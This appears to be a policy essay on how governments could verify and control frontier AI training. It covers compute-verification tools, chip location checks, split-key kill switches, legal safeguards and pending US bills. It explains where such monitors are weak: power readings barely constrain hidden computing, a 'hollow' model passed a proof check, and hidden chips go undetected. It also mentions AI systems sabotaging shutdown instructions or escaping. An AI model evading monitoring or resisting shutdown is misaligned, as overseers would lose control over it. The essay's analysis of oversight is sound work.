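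A Chinese technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks that a company must check for. Some of them, such as discrimination, breaches of privacy and theft of trade secrets, might also appear on a Western regulator's list. The first eight are violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to subvert state power or harming the country's image. The company needs a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of those it is tested on. It also needs 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of these. The second test stops a company from passing by making its model refuse everything that mentions politics. In 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials were also testing companies' models themselves, with many questions about political subjects and President Xi Jinping.

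AISI also studies whether safeguards hold, for instance by checking whether a model will help with a cyberattack. A tester can use much the same software, with only the questions changed, to measure whether a model refuses to explain how to make nerve gas or to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. When AISI took its present name in 2025, it gave up research on bias and freedom of speech, according to DIGIT. Some defenders of free expression regretted losing a public check on what AI companies suppress. A libertarian may be relieved, because a state institute that doesn't grade models on their opinions is further from the Chinese system.

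AISI also can't stop a company from releasing a model that fails its tests, while the Cyberspace Administration can. British MPs have proposed a regulator that could prohibit deployment, so it would matter a great deal who writes its list of forbidden answers and whether the public can read it.

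## Can technology limit what a monitor learns?

A regulator with the power to prohibit a model would need evidence about how the company trained it. The most direct evidence is the company's code, its data and the model's weights (its trained parameters). Rivals and spies would pay a lot for any of these, and the data may include customers' conversations. Privacy-preserving verification is meant to answer one agreed question, such as whether a training run stayed below a limit, without revealing anything else.

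### One training run, step by step

Suppose the law limits training to 10²⁶ operations, and a developer rents the 29,000 chips from the earlier example for a hundred days. The developer declares that it spent fifty days training a model and fifty answering customers' questions. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, the training would have taken 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the limit. An inspector wants to confirm the declaration without seeing the code, data or weights.

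During training, the developer regularly saves a snapshot of the weights and a record of the data used since the last snapshot. It runs each file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and sends the inspector only the strings. In practice, nobody can work out the file from its string or find a different file that produces the same string. The strings therefore serve as a cryptographic commitment, which lets the developer keep the files secret but prevents it from later passing off different files as the originals.

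A developer might leave some files out, so the inspector also needs commitments that don't depend on the developer's honesty. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device that would sit on every cable between the chips and the outside world, hash all the traffic and pass only the hashes to the inspector. An optical splitter would let the developer see everything the inspector receives, so neither side would have to trust the other's processors. The device is still a design, and they estimate that a demonstration would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

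Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the developer has to produce the files behind them. If the developer has falsified a share *p* of its records, the chance that *k* random challenges hit at least one of them is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. When one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 challenges have a 96% chance of finding one, however many records there are. When one in ten is false, 30 challenges give the same chance.

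The developer takes these files to a sealed facility, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls a trusted cluster. The inspector supplies and guards the computers there so that the developer can't fake a result, while the developer controls what leaves the building so that the inspector can't steal anything. Inside, a program loads one snapshot, repeats the training up to the next one and compares the resulting weights with the saved ones. They should match closely, though perhaps not exactly, because large AI computations can vary slightly from run to run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates this kind of replay as still needing research.

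The program also counts the operations. A common approximation is six operations per parameter per training token, so training a model with 500 billion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The facility then releases the agreed answer, yes or no. Even a separate verdict on each of 3,200 challenges would fill only 400 bytes, while the model's weights would fill about a trillion bytes.

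The inspector still has to check that the chips didn't also do secret training. Power meters can help, because every operation uses energy. But the energy per operation varies, and *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found in tests on an older Nvidia chip that power readings alone limit hidden computing only weakly. In the most favourable case studied, the inspector could also re-run declared work and had other information about the chips. The amount of computing that could be hidden then fell to less than a tenth of what the machines could do at full speed.

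If that also held for the 29,000 chips, which can each perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, a tenth of their capacity over a hundred days would be 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Adding the declared training gives 7.5 × 10²⁵, so the developer would pass. This evidence wouldn't be enough for the inspector to clear a developer that declared 9 × 10²⁵, even if that developer were just as honest.

None of this covers chips that the inspector doesn't know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a comparison of eight proposals for international agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue that the search for hidden chips will fail before the other controls do, as dangerous models come to need less computing power. They report that Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million belong to smaller known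 companies as well as unknown ones, so most may be in ordinary use, but 29,000 chips would be less than 1% of them.

### Doing without the sealed building

Confidential computing, which Amazon and Microsoft offer their cloud customers, could replace the sealed building with a protected area inside a chip. The developer and the inspector would each encrypt what they want to keep secret, such as the weights and the test questions. They would agree on a program and let only that program, running on particular hardware, decrypt the files. The chip would then run the program and sign the result, so both sides would know it came from the code they had approved.

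Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of this technology, and Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues doubt that present versions would withstand a determined government. Chip companies design mainly for speed, and the inspector may not trust the factory that made the chip. Hardware faults usually can't be repaired after manufacture, so the chips might have to be replaced. Replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

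A zero-knowledge proof would need neither a sealed building nor a trusted chip. Suppose a woman wants to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, differ in colour, without telling him which is which. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. She says whether he swapped them, and they repeat this twenty times. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right every time would be about one in a million. He ends up convinced but still doesn't know which ball is red.

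In principle, a developer could use similar mathematics to prove that it trained a model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Producing such a proof currently takes far more computing than the calculation it verifies, so it isn't feasible for a frontier training run. Researchers have produced proofs for the easier case of a model answering questions, but Kimpson and colleagues cite work from 2026 in which a "hollow" model passed such a check with little computing.

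### What each layer reveals

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, each meant to catch violations even if the others fail. They drew on 18 expert interviews and considered only computing that uses thousands of chips for months. The sixth layer, national intelligence agencies, already operates and needs nobody's consent. The table covers the other five.

| Layer | What it reveals | To whom | How ready it is |
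|---|---|---|---|
| Features on the chip | Which code, data and model the chip used | A sealed program, which gives the inspector a verdict | Early versions exist, but probably aren't secure enough |
| Network taps | Traffic between chips, or in and out of the data centre | The inspector gets hashes, and a sealed facility gets the records it picks | Designs exist, and the strongest versions need new hardware |
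| Power sensors | How much electricity the chips use | The inspector | Meters exist, but the estimates are rough |
| Whistleblowers | What an employee knows about a violation | The inspector, in confidence | Could start soon |
| Interviews | What employees say, and perhaps whether they seem to be lying | The inspector | Could start soon, with uncertain results |

The layers that could start soon are the ones that involve questioning people. Governing chips was attractive partly because it might spare governments from watching researchers, but for now inspectors can't rely on the chips and would have to depend on what researchers' colleagues tell them. Baker et al. would limit interviews to narrow, agreed questions and decline to recommend research on better lie detectors because governments could abuse them. Some of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare go further and include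 monitoring where AI researchers work.

Whistleblowing is easier to defend, because an employee chooses to speak. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill that would give people who report chip smuggling 10 to 30% of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill would also forbid employers to retaliate. An inspector has many possible sources on a large project. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to its Gemini models. But as AI systems take over more of the work, fewer people will know enough to report anything.

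Network taps create a privacy risk for users. The inspector sees only hashes, but the developer has to keep the original files to answer later challenges. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues, those files include the prompts and answers that pass between customers and the model. The legal charity's conversations would stay secret from the inspector, but its AI provider would have to store them for as long as the rules required. That is incompatible with zero data retention. It would also create records that would otherwise not exist, and someone could later steal them or obtain them by court order. Requiring the inspector to make challenges within a few days would reduce the risk, but it would also mean missing violations that come to light later.

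### Where is the chip?

A location check reveals much less. As Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, a server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, and the chip returns a reply that proves its identity. The delay limits how far away the chip can be. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip from Singapore to Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away, takes at least 3 milliseconds, and one to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, takes at least 26. If a server in Singapore gets a genuine reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip isn't in Shenzhen. A slow reply proves little, because the network may be busy. Either way, the check doesn't reveal who is using the chip or what for.

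The Chip Security Act would make such checks a condition of exporting advanced AI chips. The original May 2025 bill, published by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, gave officials 180 days to require location verification. Later versions are looser. A July 2025 draft on the House Rules Committee's website would also accept regular audits at the buyer's premises. A June 2026 amendment, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), gives officials a year to require some mechanism for "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone somewhere forbidden.

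A House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to none in March 2026. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include the bill in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but had not yet voted on the final text of this one. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, the bill would also require chipmakers to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users.

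Nvidia long resisted this kind of control. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches and should never have them, because hackers and hostile governments would exploit them. He cited the Clipper chip as a warning. He said features for finding or erasing a phone remotely were different because the phone's owner controls them. Days before he wrote this, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in chips it sold there.

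On 30 November 2026, three days before its chief executive faced a Senate committee, Nvidia announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Eastland reports that the software can track processors' locations for American government audits. The customers know about the software, so it doesn't have to be a backdoor, and it isn't a kill switch. But they can't refuse it and keep buying from Nvidia, so it no longer passes the test of owner control that Reber applied to phones.

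### Whoever holds the key

The Act requires a way to locate a chip but not a way to turn it off, although it also tells officials to study further safeguards. Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include kill switches. Offline licensing can shut off a chip without sending it a signal. The chip works at full speed only while it has a current licence, which is a message signed with a secret key. When the licence runs out, the chip slows down or stops unless the holder of the key signs another.

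A chip can check that a signature is genuine, but not why the holder signed or refused to sign. The same mechanism would therefore work for an honest regulator, a thief who had stolen the key, or a later president who wanted to silence a company. It would also remove some of the people who could refuse an order. When officials wanted Fable withdrawn in June 2026, they had to send Anthropic a letter, and its staff had to decide how to respond. With a shut-off key, the officials could have stopped the chips themselves.

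Splitting the key among several people can make this kind of abuse harder. One method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line. The key is the height at which a secret line crosses the vertical axis, and two people each know one other point on the line. Together they can work out the key, but either of them alone knows nothing about it. If the curve is a parabola, it takes three people. Modern methods let the holders sign a message jointly without ever putting the key together in one place.

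Suppose five parties each hold a share of a key that can turn chips off. In this example, whose numbers are invented, each party decides independently and has a 10% chance of supporting an abusive shut-off and a 90% chance of supporting a justified one.

| Who must sign to turn the chips off | Chance that an abusive shut-off succeeds | Chance that a justified shut-off succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 10% | 90% |
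| Any three of five | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| All five | 0.001% | 59% |

Requiring three signatures out of five improves both results, so it appeals to people who fear AI and to people who fear the state. The improvement depends on the holders' independence. If three of the five answer to the same president, the chance of abuse returns to about 10%. The Clipper chip scheme had this weakness because agencies of one government held both key halves. Holders in different countries, or a mixture of officials, companies and civil liberties groups, would be harder to control as a group, though a government can still pressure everyone within its borders.

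Requiring every party to sign protects a developer when the signatures are needed to turn its chips off, because any one party can refuse, but it also lets any one party block a training run when the signatures are needed to start it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes proposals of the second kind, in which a large run can't begin until every required party has signed. If each of five parties independently has a 10% chance of refusing for a bad reason, the chance that at least one of them blocks a harmless run is 41%.

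Baker and colleagues mention a milder arrangement that would give the inspector "visibility but not veto power". The developer itself would issue the licences from a few designated chips, and the inspector would watch all communication with them. The inspector would learn of every licence but couldn't refuse one. An anti-authoritarian should prefer this to a split key, because it gives no outsider the power to shut off the chips. But an inspector who sees a dangerous run can only report it and hope that someone else acts in time.

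### A private answer and a public power

These tools could remove much of the privacy objection, which is about who sees the content. If they worked as intended, the inspector would learn that a run stayed below 10²⁶ operations without seeing any prompts, code or employees' messages. A defender of privacy could then accept checks on large training runs, if the rules didn't also force companies to store what customers wrote. Companies would also have less reason to fear for their trade secrets.

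Limiting what a monitor learns doesn't answer the objections to the power to forbid. A follower of Nozick who thinks the state has no right to stop a harmless run won't change his mind because the state learns nothing else about it. An anti-authoritarian may even worry more, because people tolerate a control more easily when it doesn't expose them. If Plan A's monitored data centres leaked no conversations, the two governments would still decide how many chips the world could have. Splitting the key changes who has to agree before anyone uses such a power. The developer and the public get a share of the key only if someone decides to give them one, and the holders could still agree on something unjust, which courts and legislatures would have to deal with.

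Classical liberals could accept a sealed program that checks computation against a published limit of 10²⁶ operations. But a secret test for dangerous capabilities has the same fault as the classified threshold in the 2026 executive order, and sealing the test inside a chip makes it easier to keep secret.

Republicans have a related complaint. Releasing only "yes" or "no" protects the developer's secrets, but a developer that receives a "no" has no evidence to show a judge. It could ask for the test to be repeated in front of a neutral expert, which would reveal an error in the machinery but not a badly chosen test. To contest the test itself, it would need to see the questions and how the program scored the answers, which the inspector may have hidden so that companies couldn't train their models to pass.

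## Which legal limits would keep these powers within bounds?

A law can limit when officials may act, or let someone else review their decisions afterwards. Different limits prevent different abuses. For example, a rule requiring an agency to delete old records protects people's privacy but doesn't help a company whose model the agency has shut down by mistake.

### A safeguard for each failure

| What could go wrong | Safeguard | How it could still fail |
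|---|---|---|
| Officials extend the power to smaller users | A statute with a narrow scope | The legislature widens it after a scare |
| Companies can't tell what the rules forbid | Published criteria | The criteria are too vague to help |
| Officials act from a hidden motive | Written reasons | Lawyers compose the reasons afterwards |
| A wrongful order ruins a company before anyone checks it | Prompt judicial review | Judges defer to claims about national security |
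| Officials read people's prompts | Warrants for content | Emergency exceptions become routine |
| Another agency uses the records against people | Purpose limitation | The law has exceptions |
| A later government inherits the records | Deletion dates | Copies survive elsewhere |
| An emergency power becomes permanent | A sunset clause, which ends the law on a set date | The legislature renews it out of habit |
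| Model testers end up working for police or spies | A separate evaluator | Officials ask for informal favours |
| Nobody outside the executive knows what it did | Reports to the legislature | The president's allies ignore them |
| A company pays for an official's mistake | Compensation | Officials hesitate to act at all |

Sastry and colleagues want as many limits as possible in the statute, where an agency can't remove them. The statute would define which controls the agency may use, what information it may request and whom it may regulate. They also suggest public comment on draft rules, whistleblower protections, inspectors general, consumer advocates inside the regulator, advisory boards and public reports.

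The statute could also leave out consumer hardware. Sastry and colleagues estimate that fewer than one in 400,000 chips made in 2022 were high-end AI chips for data centres, so a law limited to those would not cover phones, laptops or games consoles. But they warn that someone might one day train a dangerous model on many linked gaming chips. They propose that regulators review thresholds and lists of controlled chips at least once a year, which could loosen or tighten the rules.

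The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before Congress, would let officials raise its threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it, so they could not extend the law to smaller developers without going back to Congress. The drawback is that the bill's emergency powers would not cover a model below the threshold that proved dangerous.

Purpose limitation is harder to enforce, because almost every such law has exceptions. American law has kept tax returns confidential since the 1970s, with an exception for some criminal investigations. In 2025 the tax authority relied on that exception to give immigration officers tens of thousands of taxpayers' addresses. A federal judge later ruled that it had broken the law, but the officers already had the addresses. A deletion date might have protected some of those people better, because the tax authority could not have shared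 addresses it had already deleted.

### Do emergency powers shrink again?

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that the American government grows like a ratchet. Officials take new powers in a war or a depression and later give up many but not all of them, so each crisis leaves the government larger than it would otherwise have been. Federal spending rose from about $0.7 billion in 1916 to $18.5 billion in 1919, then settled at around $3 billion a year in the 1920s. Adjusted for inflation, that was still more than twice the 1916 level, although roughly half of it paid for the war's debts and veterans.

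Higgs thought spending figures miss much of the change, because a crisis also alters what the law permits and what people will accept. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to control wartime commerce. In March 1933, in peacetime, President Roosevelt used it to close every bank in the country, and Congress approved his action three days later.

Critics doubt that the ratchet is a general rule. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued in *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003) that its proponents rarely explain why powers would only grow, and that American civil liberties recovered after earlier wars. Government also grew in countries without the same crises, such as Sweden, which stayed out of both world wars and still ended up with a larger state than the United States. Legislatures sometimes take powers back. After a Senate committee exposed decades of spying on political activists,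 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which required officials to get a court order before tapping Americans' telephones for intelligence purposes.

The critics are probably right that nothing forces a government to grow after every crisis. Even so, an old statute remains available to anyone who finds a new use for it, as Roosevelt did with the 1917 act and officials did with export law in June 2026. A sunset clause is the most direct remedy, because the power expires unless the legislature votes to keep it.

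### Section 702

Section 702, which Congress added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008, combines several of these safeguards. It lets the government collect foreigners' messages from American companies without a separate warrant for each person. The collection must have a foreign intelligence purpose, and a special court approves the procedures every year. Agencies must report to Congress and delete most unused messages after about five years. The law expires unless Congress renews it.

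Foreigners write to Americans, so the collection contains Americans' messages too. FBI agents could search it for an American's name without a warrant. The government's annual transparency reports count those searches:

| Twelve months to November | FBI searches for Americans' data |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Up to 1.3 million, on an older method of counting |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
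| 2024 | 5,518 |

More than half of the searches in 2021 came from agents looking up possible victims in one investigation into foreign hackers. Many other searches lacked such a justification. In October 2018 the court found that the FBI's procedures violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. Among other things, the FBI had searched for 70,000 email addresses and other identifiers of people with access to its buildings and systems. An opinion released in 2023 described more than 278,000 improper searches. Agents had looked up people arrested at protests after the police killing of George Floyd, suspects in the Capitol riot and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

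In January 2018, months before the first of these rulings, Congress began requiring agents to get a court order to read the results of searches in some ordinary criminal cases. Official statistics for the next several years recorded no such order. The FBI's own changes in 2021 and 2022 seem to have achieved much more. Its software had included Section 702 data in searches by default, but agents now had to choose to include it and needed a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. Searches fell by 96% in a year.

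In 2024 Congress renewed the law for two years and required FBI agents to get a supervisor's or lawyer's approval for every search for an American. An amendment that would have required a warrant failed in the House in a 212–212 tie. The 2024 count of these searches may be too low, since the Justice Department found that agents had also used a filter whose searches the FBI didn't record.

Defenders of Section 702 can fairly say that its safeguards eventually worked, because the surveillance court published the violations and recorded searches fell by more than 99%. But this took over a decade, and the court relied largely on the government to report its own mistakes. Ordinary courts were even slower. In the case of a man arrested in 2011, a federal judge in New York held that warrantless searches had violated the Fourth Amendment, in a decision made public in 2025. Most people whose names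 agents searched never found out, so they could not sue.

The sunset clause gave Congress a reason to revisit the law, but Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. By then intelligence agencies relied on it, and members who let it expire would have taken the blame for the next attack. An AI regulator that stored people's prompts and promised to limit searches of them would, like the FBI, already have the data. A defender of privacy should therefore care more about limiting collection than about limiting later use.

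### A narrower regime

Nuclear inspections have a much narrower scope. Under the standard agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency count a country's nuclear material and check seals and cameras to detect the loss of enough material for a bomb, which the agency sets at 8 kilograms for plutonium. The agreement requires them to collect only the information they need and to protect commercial secrets, and their records of fuel rods would not help an official persecute a journalist.

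The inspectors' narrow powers also made them easier to deceive. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly. They had mostly been checking material Iraq declared. In 1997 the agency adopted a stronger agreement that lets inspectors visit other places at short notice. Each country decides whether to accept it, and some have refused. Nuclear inspection expanded too, but governments negotiated the change in public, whereas Americans learned about many of the FBI's searches years later.

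Iraq also offers a reason to keep spies away from inspectors. In the 1990s a separate United Nations commission searched the country for banned weapons. American intelligence officers used its work as cover to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications. Newspapers reported this in 1999, confirming what Iraq had long alleged. If a testing institute passed a foreign company's secrets to an intelligence agency, other companies would have a reason to withhold their models from the institute.

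Counting large stocks of AI chips is fairly similar to counting plutonium, and a law could limit inspectors to that task. Tapping a data centre's traffic is closer to surveillance under Section 702. But Sastry and colleagues point out that chips aren't radioactive, so border officials can't detect smuggled chips the way they can detect uranium. A narrow chip inspectorate would probably miss some hidden stocks, as the nuclear inspectors did, and then its supporters would ask for more power.

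### An order to take a model offline, day by day

Suppose the Commerce Department learns of a flaw in an AI model that might let attackers disable hospital computers, and orders the developer to take the model offline. The table shows how the order would proceed under three sets of rules. The second is the emergency procedure in the FRONTIER Act, assuming the department decides there is no time for a warning and the developer challenges the order the next day. The third is an invented law with stronger safeguards.

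| Day | No safeguards | FRONTIER Act | Stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer gets a letter without reasons. | The order states its preliminary basis, what would end it and any repair that would help. | The same, and the order may block only the dangerous function if that is enough. |
| 3 | The developer guesses what to repair. | Congress has a copy. | A judge hears the evidence, in private if necessary. |
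| 15 | Private negotiations continue. | The department must have answered a request to lift the order. | The order ends unless the judge has extended it. Independent testers report. |
| 31 | Private negotiations continue. | The department must have held a hearing, shown its evidence and ruled. | The public can read a summary. |
| 38 | The order lasts as long as officials want. | The order lapses unless the department has issued a final one, which the developer can take to court. | The developer can claim compensation if the order was unjustified. |

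A final order under the bill requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, though the department can renew it with a new finding each time. This is a great improvement on a letter without reasons, but the department also decides the first challenge to its own order. Before the department issued a final order, a court could review the provisional one only on a claim that the law itself, or the Commerce Secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. It is doubtful whether a claim like Anthropic's, that officials had used a law to punish it for its opinions, would qualify.

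Officials withdrew the order against Fable after 18 days. Under this procedure, a similar order could begin and end before any judge reviewed it. The department would publish final orders and decisions to lift an order, but a provisional order that lapsed might stay private unless the company or Congress revealed it.

The bill would also bar federal officials, including the president, from using any other route to restrict a frontier model because of an "imminent catastrophic risk." This is a serious attempt to stop officials from using old statutes. But the ban covers only a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A flaw that threatened one small hospital would fall below that level. Officials could then try to restrict the model under export law, where the developer would have fewer protections even though the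 danger was smaller.

A developer could ask a court to block an order that officials issued outside this procedure, but the bill doesn't compensate it for its losses. American law generally doesn't help recover such losses either. In March 1989, after anonymous telephone threats, federal inspectors found traces of cyanide in two Chilean grapes, and officials kept Chilean fruit out of the country for several days. Growers lost hundreds of millions of dollars. They argued that the laboratory had made a mistake, but an appeals court ruled that they couldn't sue over the officials' policy judgement. A compensation fund would spread such losses among the people officials were trying to protect. But if the money came out of the agency's own budget, officials might leave a dangerous model online to save money.

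### What delay costs

Safeguards take time, and sometimes the danger is real. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 10% chance the hospital flaw is real. If it is, attackers do $500 million of damage for every day the model stays online. If it isn't, every day offline costs the developer and its customers $20 million.

- **A judge must approve the order first, which takes three days.** The expected damage from waiting is 0.1 × $500 million × 3 = $150 million.
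- **Officials act at once, and a judge reviews the order after three days.** The expected cost of a needless shutdown is 0.9 × $20 million × 3 = $54 million.
- **Officials act at once, and nobody reviews the order for 45 days.** The expected cost is 0.9 × $20 million × 45 = $810 million.

Acting first and reviewing quickly costs the least, unless the chance that the flaw is real is below about 4%. If the judge is wrong one time in ten, the cost over 45 days rises from $54 million to about $340 million, mostly because the judge sometimes puts a dangerous model back online. That is still less than half the cost of having no review.

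Prompt review is harder to defend when the possible harm is catastrophic. If the flaw could cause the ten million deaths in the earlier example, valued at $100 trillion, a judge who is wrong one time in ten would add an expected loss of $1 trillion. A law could reduce this risk by keeping the model offline while officials appeal. But officials could justify any shutdown by imagining a large enough disaster, so the law should require evidence of both the size and the likelihood of the danger.

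Some supporters of the FRONTIER Act think even immediate action would come too late. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI, wants the government to be able to make companies fix known weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, notes that officials would learn of many incidents that had harmed nobody, such as a developer losing control of a model, but could act only on large events. For someone who fears the state, that limit is a safeguard, but if small incidents are the best warning of a large one, it would do harm by stopping officials from acting on them.

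### The bills in Congress

Three proposals in late 2026 would give the federal government emergency power over frontier models.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model | Companies with a hosted system that took over $100 million of computing to develop and earns at least $500 million a year | Frontier developers |
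| What allows an emergency order | An imminent catastrophic risk | Loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes 10 deaths or $100 million of damage | A "serious and immediate danger" |
| Limits on the order | Written basis and expiry dates | Proportionate to the incident | "Targeted" |
| Maximum penalty for defying an order | $10 million a day, with up to ten years in prison if wilful | $20 million a day | Civil penalties |

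The Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their own systems. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the government would have no switch of its own, so a company's staff would have to carry out each order. Officials could start by ordering one function disabled. The bill exempts personal, academic and non-commercial uses. Several of its triggers, such as a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, fit Nozick's rule because the danger comes from the machine itself.

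However, the bill gives the power to the Department of Homeland Security, which also enforces immigration law, and requires it to consult the director of national intelligence. Officials could inspect the developer's premises to check that it had obeyed. An anti-authoritarian would want the statute to bar inspectors from sharing what they find with the rest of the department.

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* reports that the sponsors cited the export controls on Fable and Mythos as evidence of how capable such models had become. A libertarian might cite the same episode as evidence of how readily officials use such a power. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute says the Act's shutdown power is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an emergency.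 He also fears that companies would meet the government's minimum standard instead of competing to be safer. Short deadlines and independent review would weaken his first objection, but they would not make a shutdown order more effective against a system that had already escaped.

The FRONTIER Act does more to separate the people who test models from the people who give orders. Private organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would assess the largest developers. They would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, but could not stop a model themselves. The bill exempts their reports from freedom of information requests, which protects trade secrets but leaves the public to rely on redacted summaries.

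The SAFE AI Act exists only as an outline, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released on 19 November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises strong oversight with "due process". The value of that promise depends on details such as how soon a developer can go before a judge.

The bills also differ on how far states may regulate AI. The FRONTIER Act would block new state duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents. *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, lists the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets of the Act. Lau and colleagues note that the version Trahan is now reworking would reportedly block only weaker state laws. The SAFE AI Act would let states adopt stronger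 ones. A company would rather follow one set of rules than fifty, but someone who fears a single captured regulator may want the states to keep some power.

Obernolte and Trahan's broader discussion draft from June would have blocked state laws on how developers build models, but the ban would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed it, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Each emergency order under the FRONTIER Act expires, but the Act sets no end date for the power to issue them.

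Other members of Congress want either less federal power or a much stricter rule. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, under which a federal standards agency would write guidelines for finding and controlling AI agents. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, which they define partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance. A ban leaves officials less discretion than an emergency power only if its definition is clear. Some models already exceed most people at mathematics, and officials would have to decide whether that meets the definition.

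Even without a new law, Congress will soon have more reason to check how officials use their existing powers. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts that the new Democratic majorities will question the Commerce Department about its export decisions and the independence of its AI testing centre. A rule that requires reports to Congress works best when government is divided like this, because the people who receive the reports want to find mistakes. When one party controls both branches, the courts and the public have to do more of the checking, and they can do so only if the law gives them access to the evidence.

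## Is the disagreement about values or about facts?

Members of Congress who disagree about whether to have an emergency power over AI models may care about different things, or they may care about the same things but expect the power to have different effects. A simple formula helps tell these disputes apart.

### A break-even test

Suppose a government is considering a permanent chip inspectorate. Its effects come down to four quantities:

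- *r* is how much it lowers the chance of a catastrophe.
- *g* is how much it lowers the chance that a company or another private group seizes power, for example in an AI-enabled coup.
- *a* is how much it raises the chance of lasting despotism by the state.
- *L* is its everyday cost to liberty, such as delay and lost privacy, even if nobody abuses it.

Let *C* be the loss from a catastrophe and *D* the loss from despotism, whoever the despot is. The inspectorate is worth having when

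*rC* + *gD* > *aD* + *L*

The numbers here are illustrative. Ruth and Paul both think despotism and catastrophe are equally bad, so *C* = *D*. They agree that the inspectorate would lower the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point, and that *g* and *L* are close to zero. Ruth supports it because she thinks it would raise the chance of despotism by 0.2 percentage points, while Paul opposes it because he thinks the increase would be 0.8 points. They have the same values and disagree only about what a government would do with an inspectorate.

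Values can still decide the matter. If Ruth came to think despotism three times as bad as catastrophe, she would count the inspectorate's added risk of despotism as 0.6 instead of 0.2, and she would oppose the inspectorate without changing any forecast. Paul could come to support it if he concluded that it would also cut the chance of a private seizure of power by 0.4 points, since 0.5 + 0.4 is more than 0.8.

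The everyday cost matters less when the state counts chips than when it reads prompts. If ten million deaths are valued at $100 trillion, as earlier, Ruth's margin of 0.3 percentage points is worth $300 billion. Registering a few hundred data centres would cost far less than that. The cost of monitoring everyone's conversations with AI might approach or exceed that figure if people stopped asking about their health, their politics or their employers.

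### Safeguards that help one side

Legal and technical safeguards can lower *a* and *L*, but they may also lower *r*. An inspector who needs several signatures to stop a training run is harder to misuse but slower to act. The table shows two safeguards that each halve the added risk of despotism, but one makes the inspectorate much less effective against catastrophe, while the other hardly changes its effectiveness.

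| Version of the inspectorate | Ruth's net benefit, in points | Paul's net benefit, in points |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.5 − 0.2 = +0.3 | 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 |
| Costly safeguard (*r* falls to 0.3) | 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.2 | 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 |
| Cheap safeguard (*r* falls to 0.45) | 0.45 − 0.1 = +0.35 | 0.45 − 0.4 = +0.05 |

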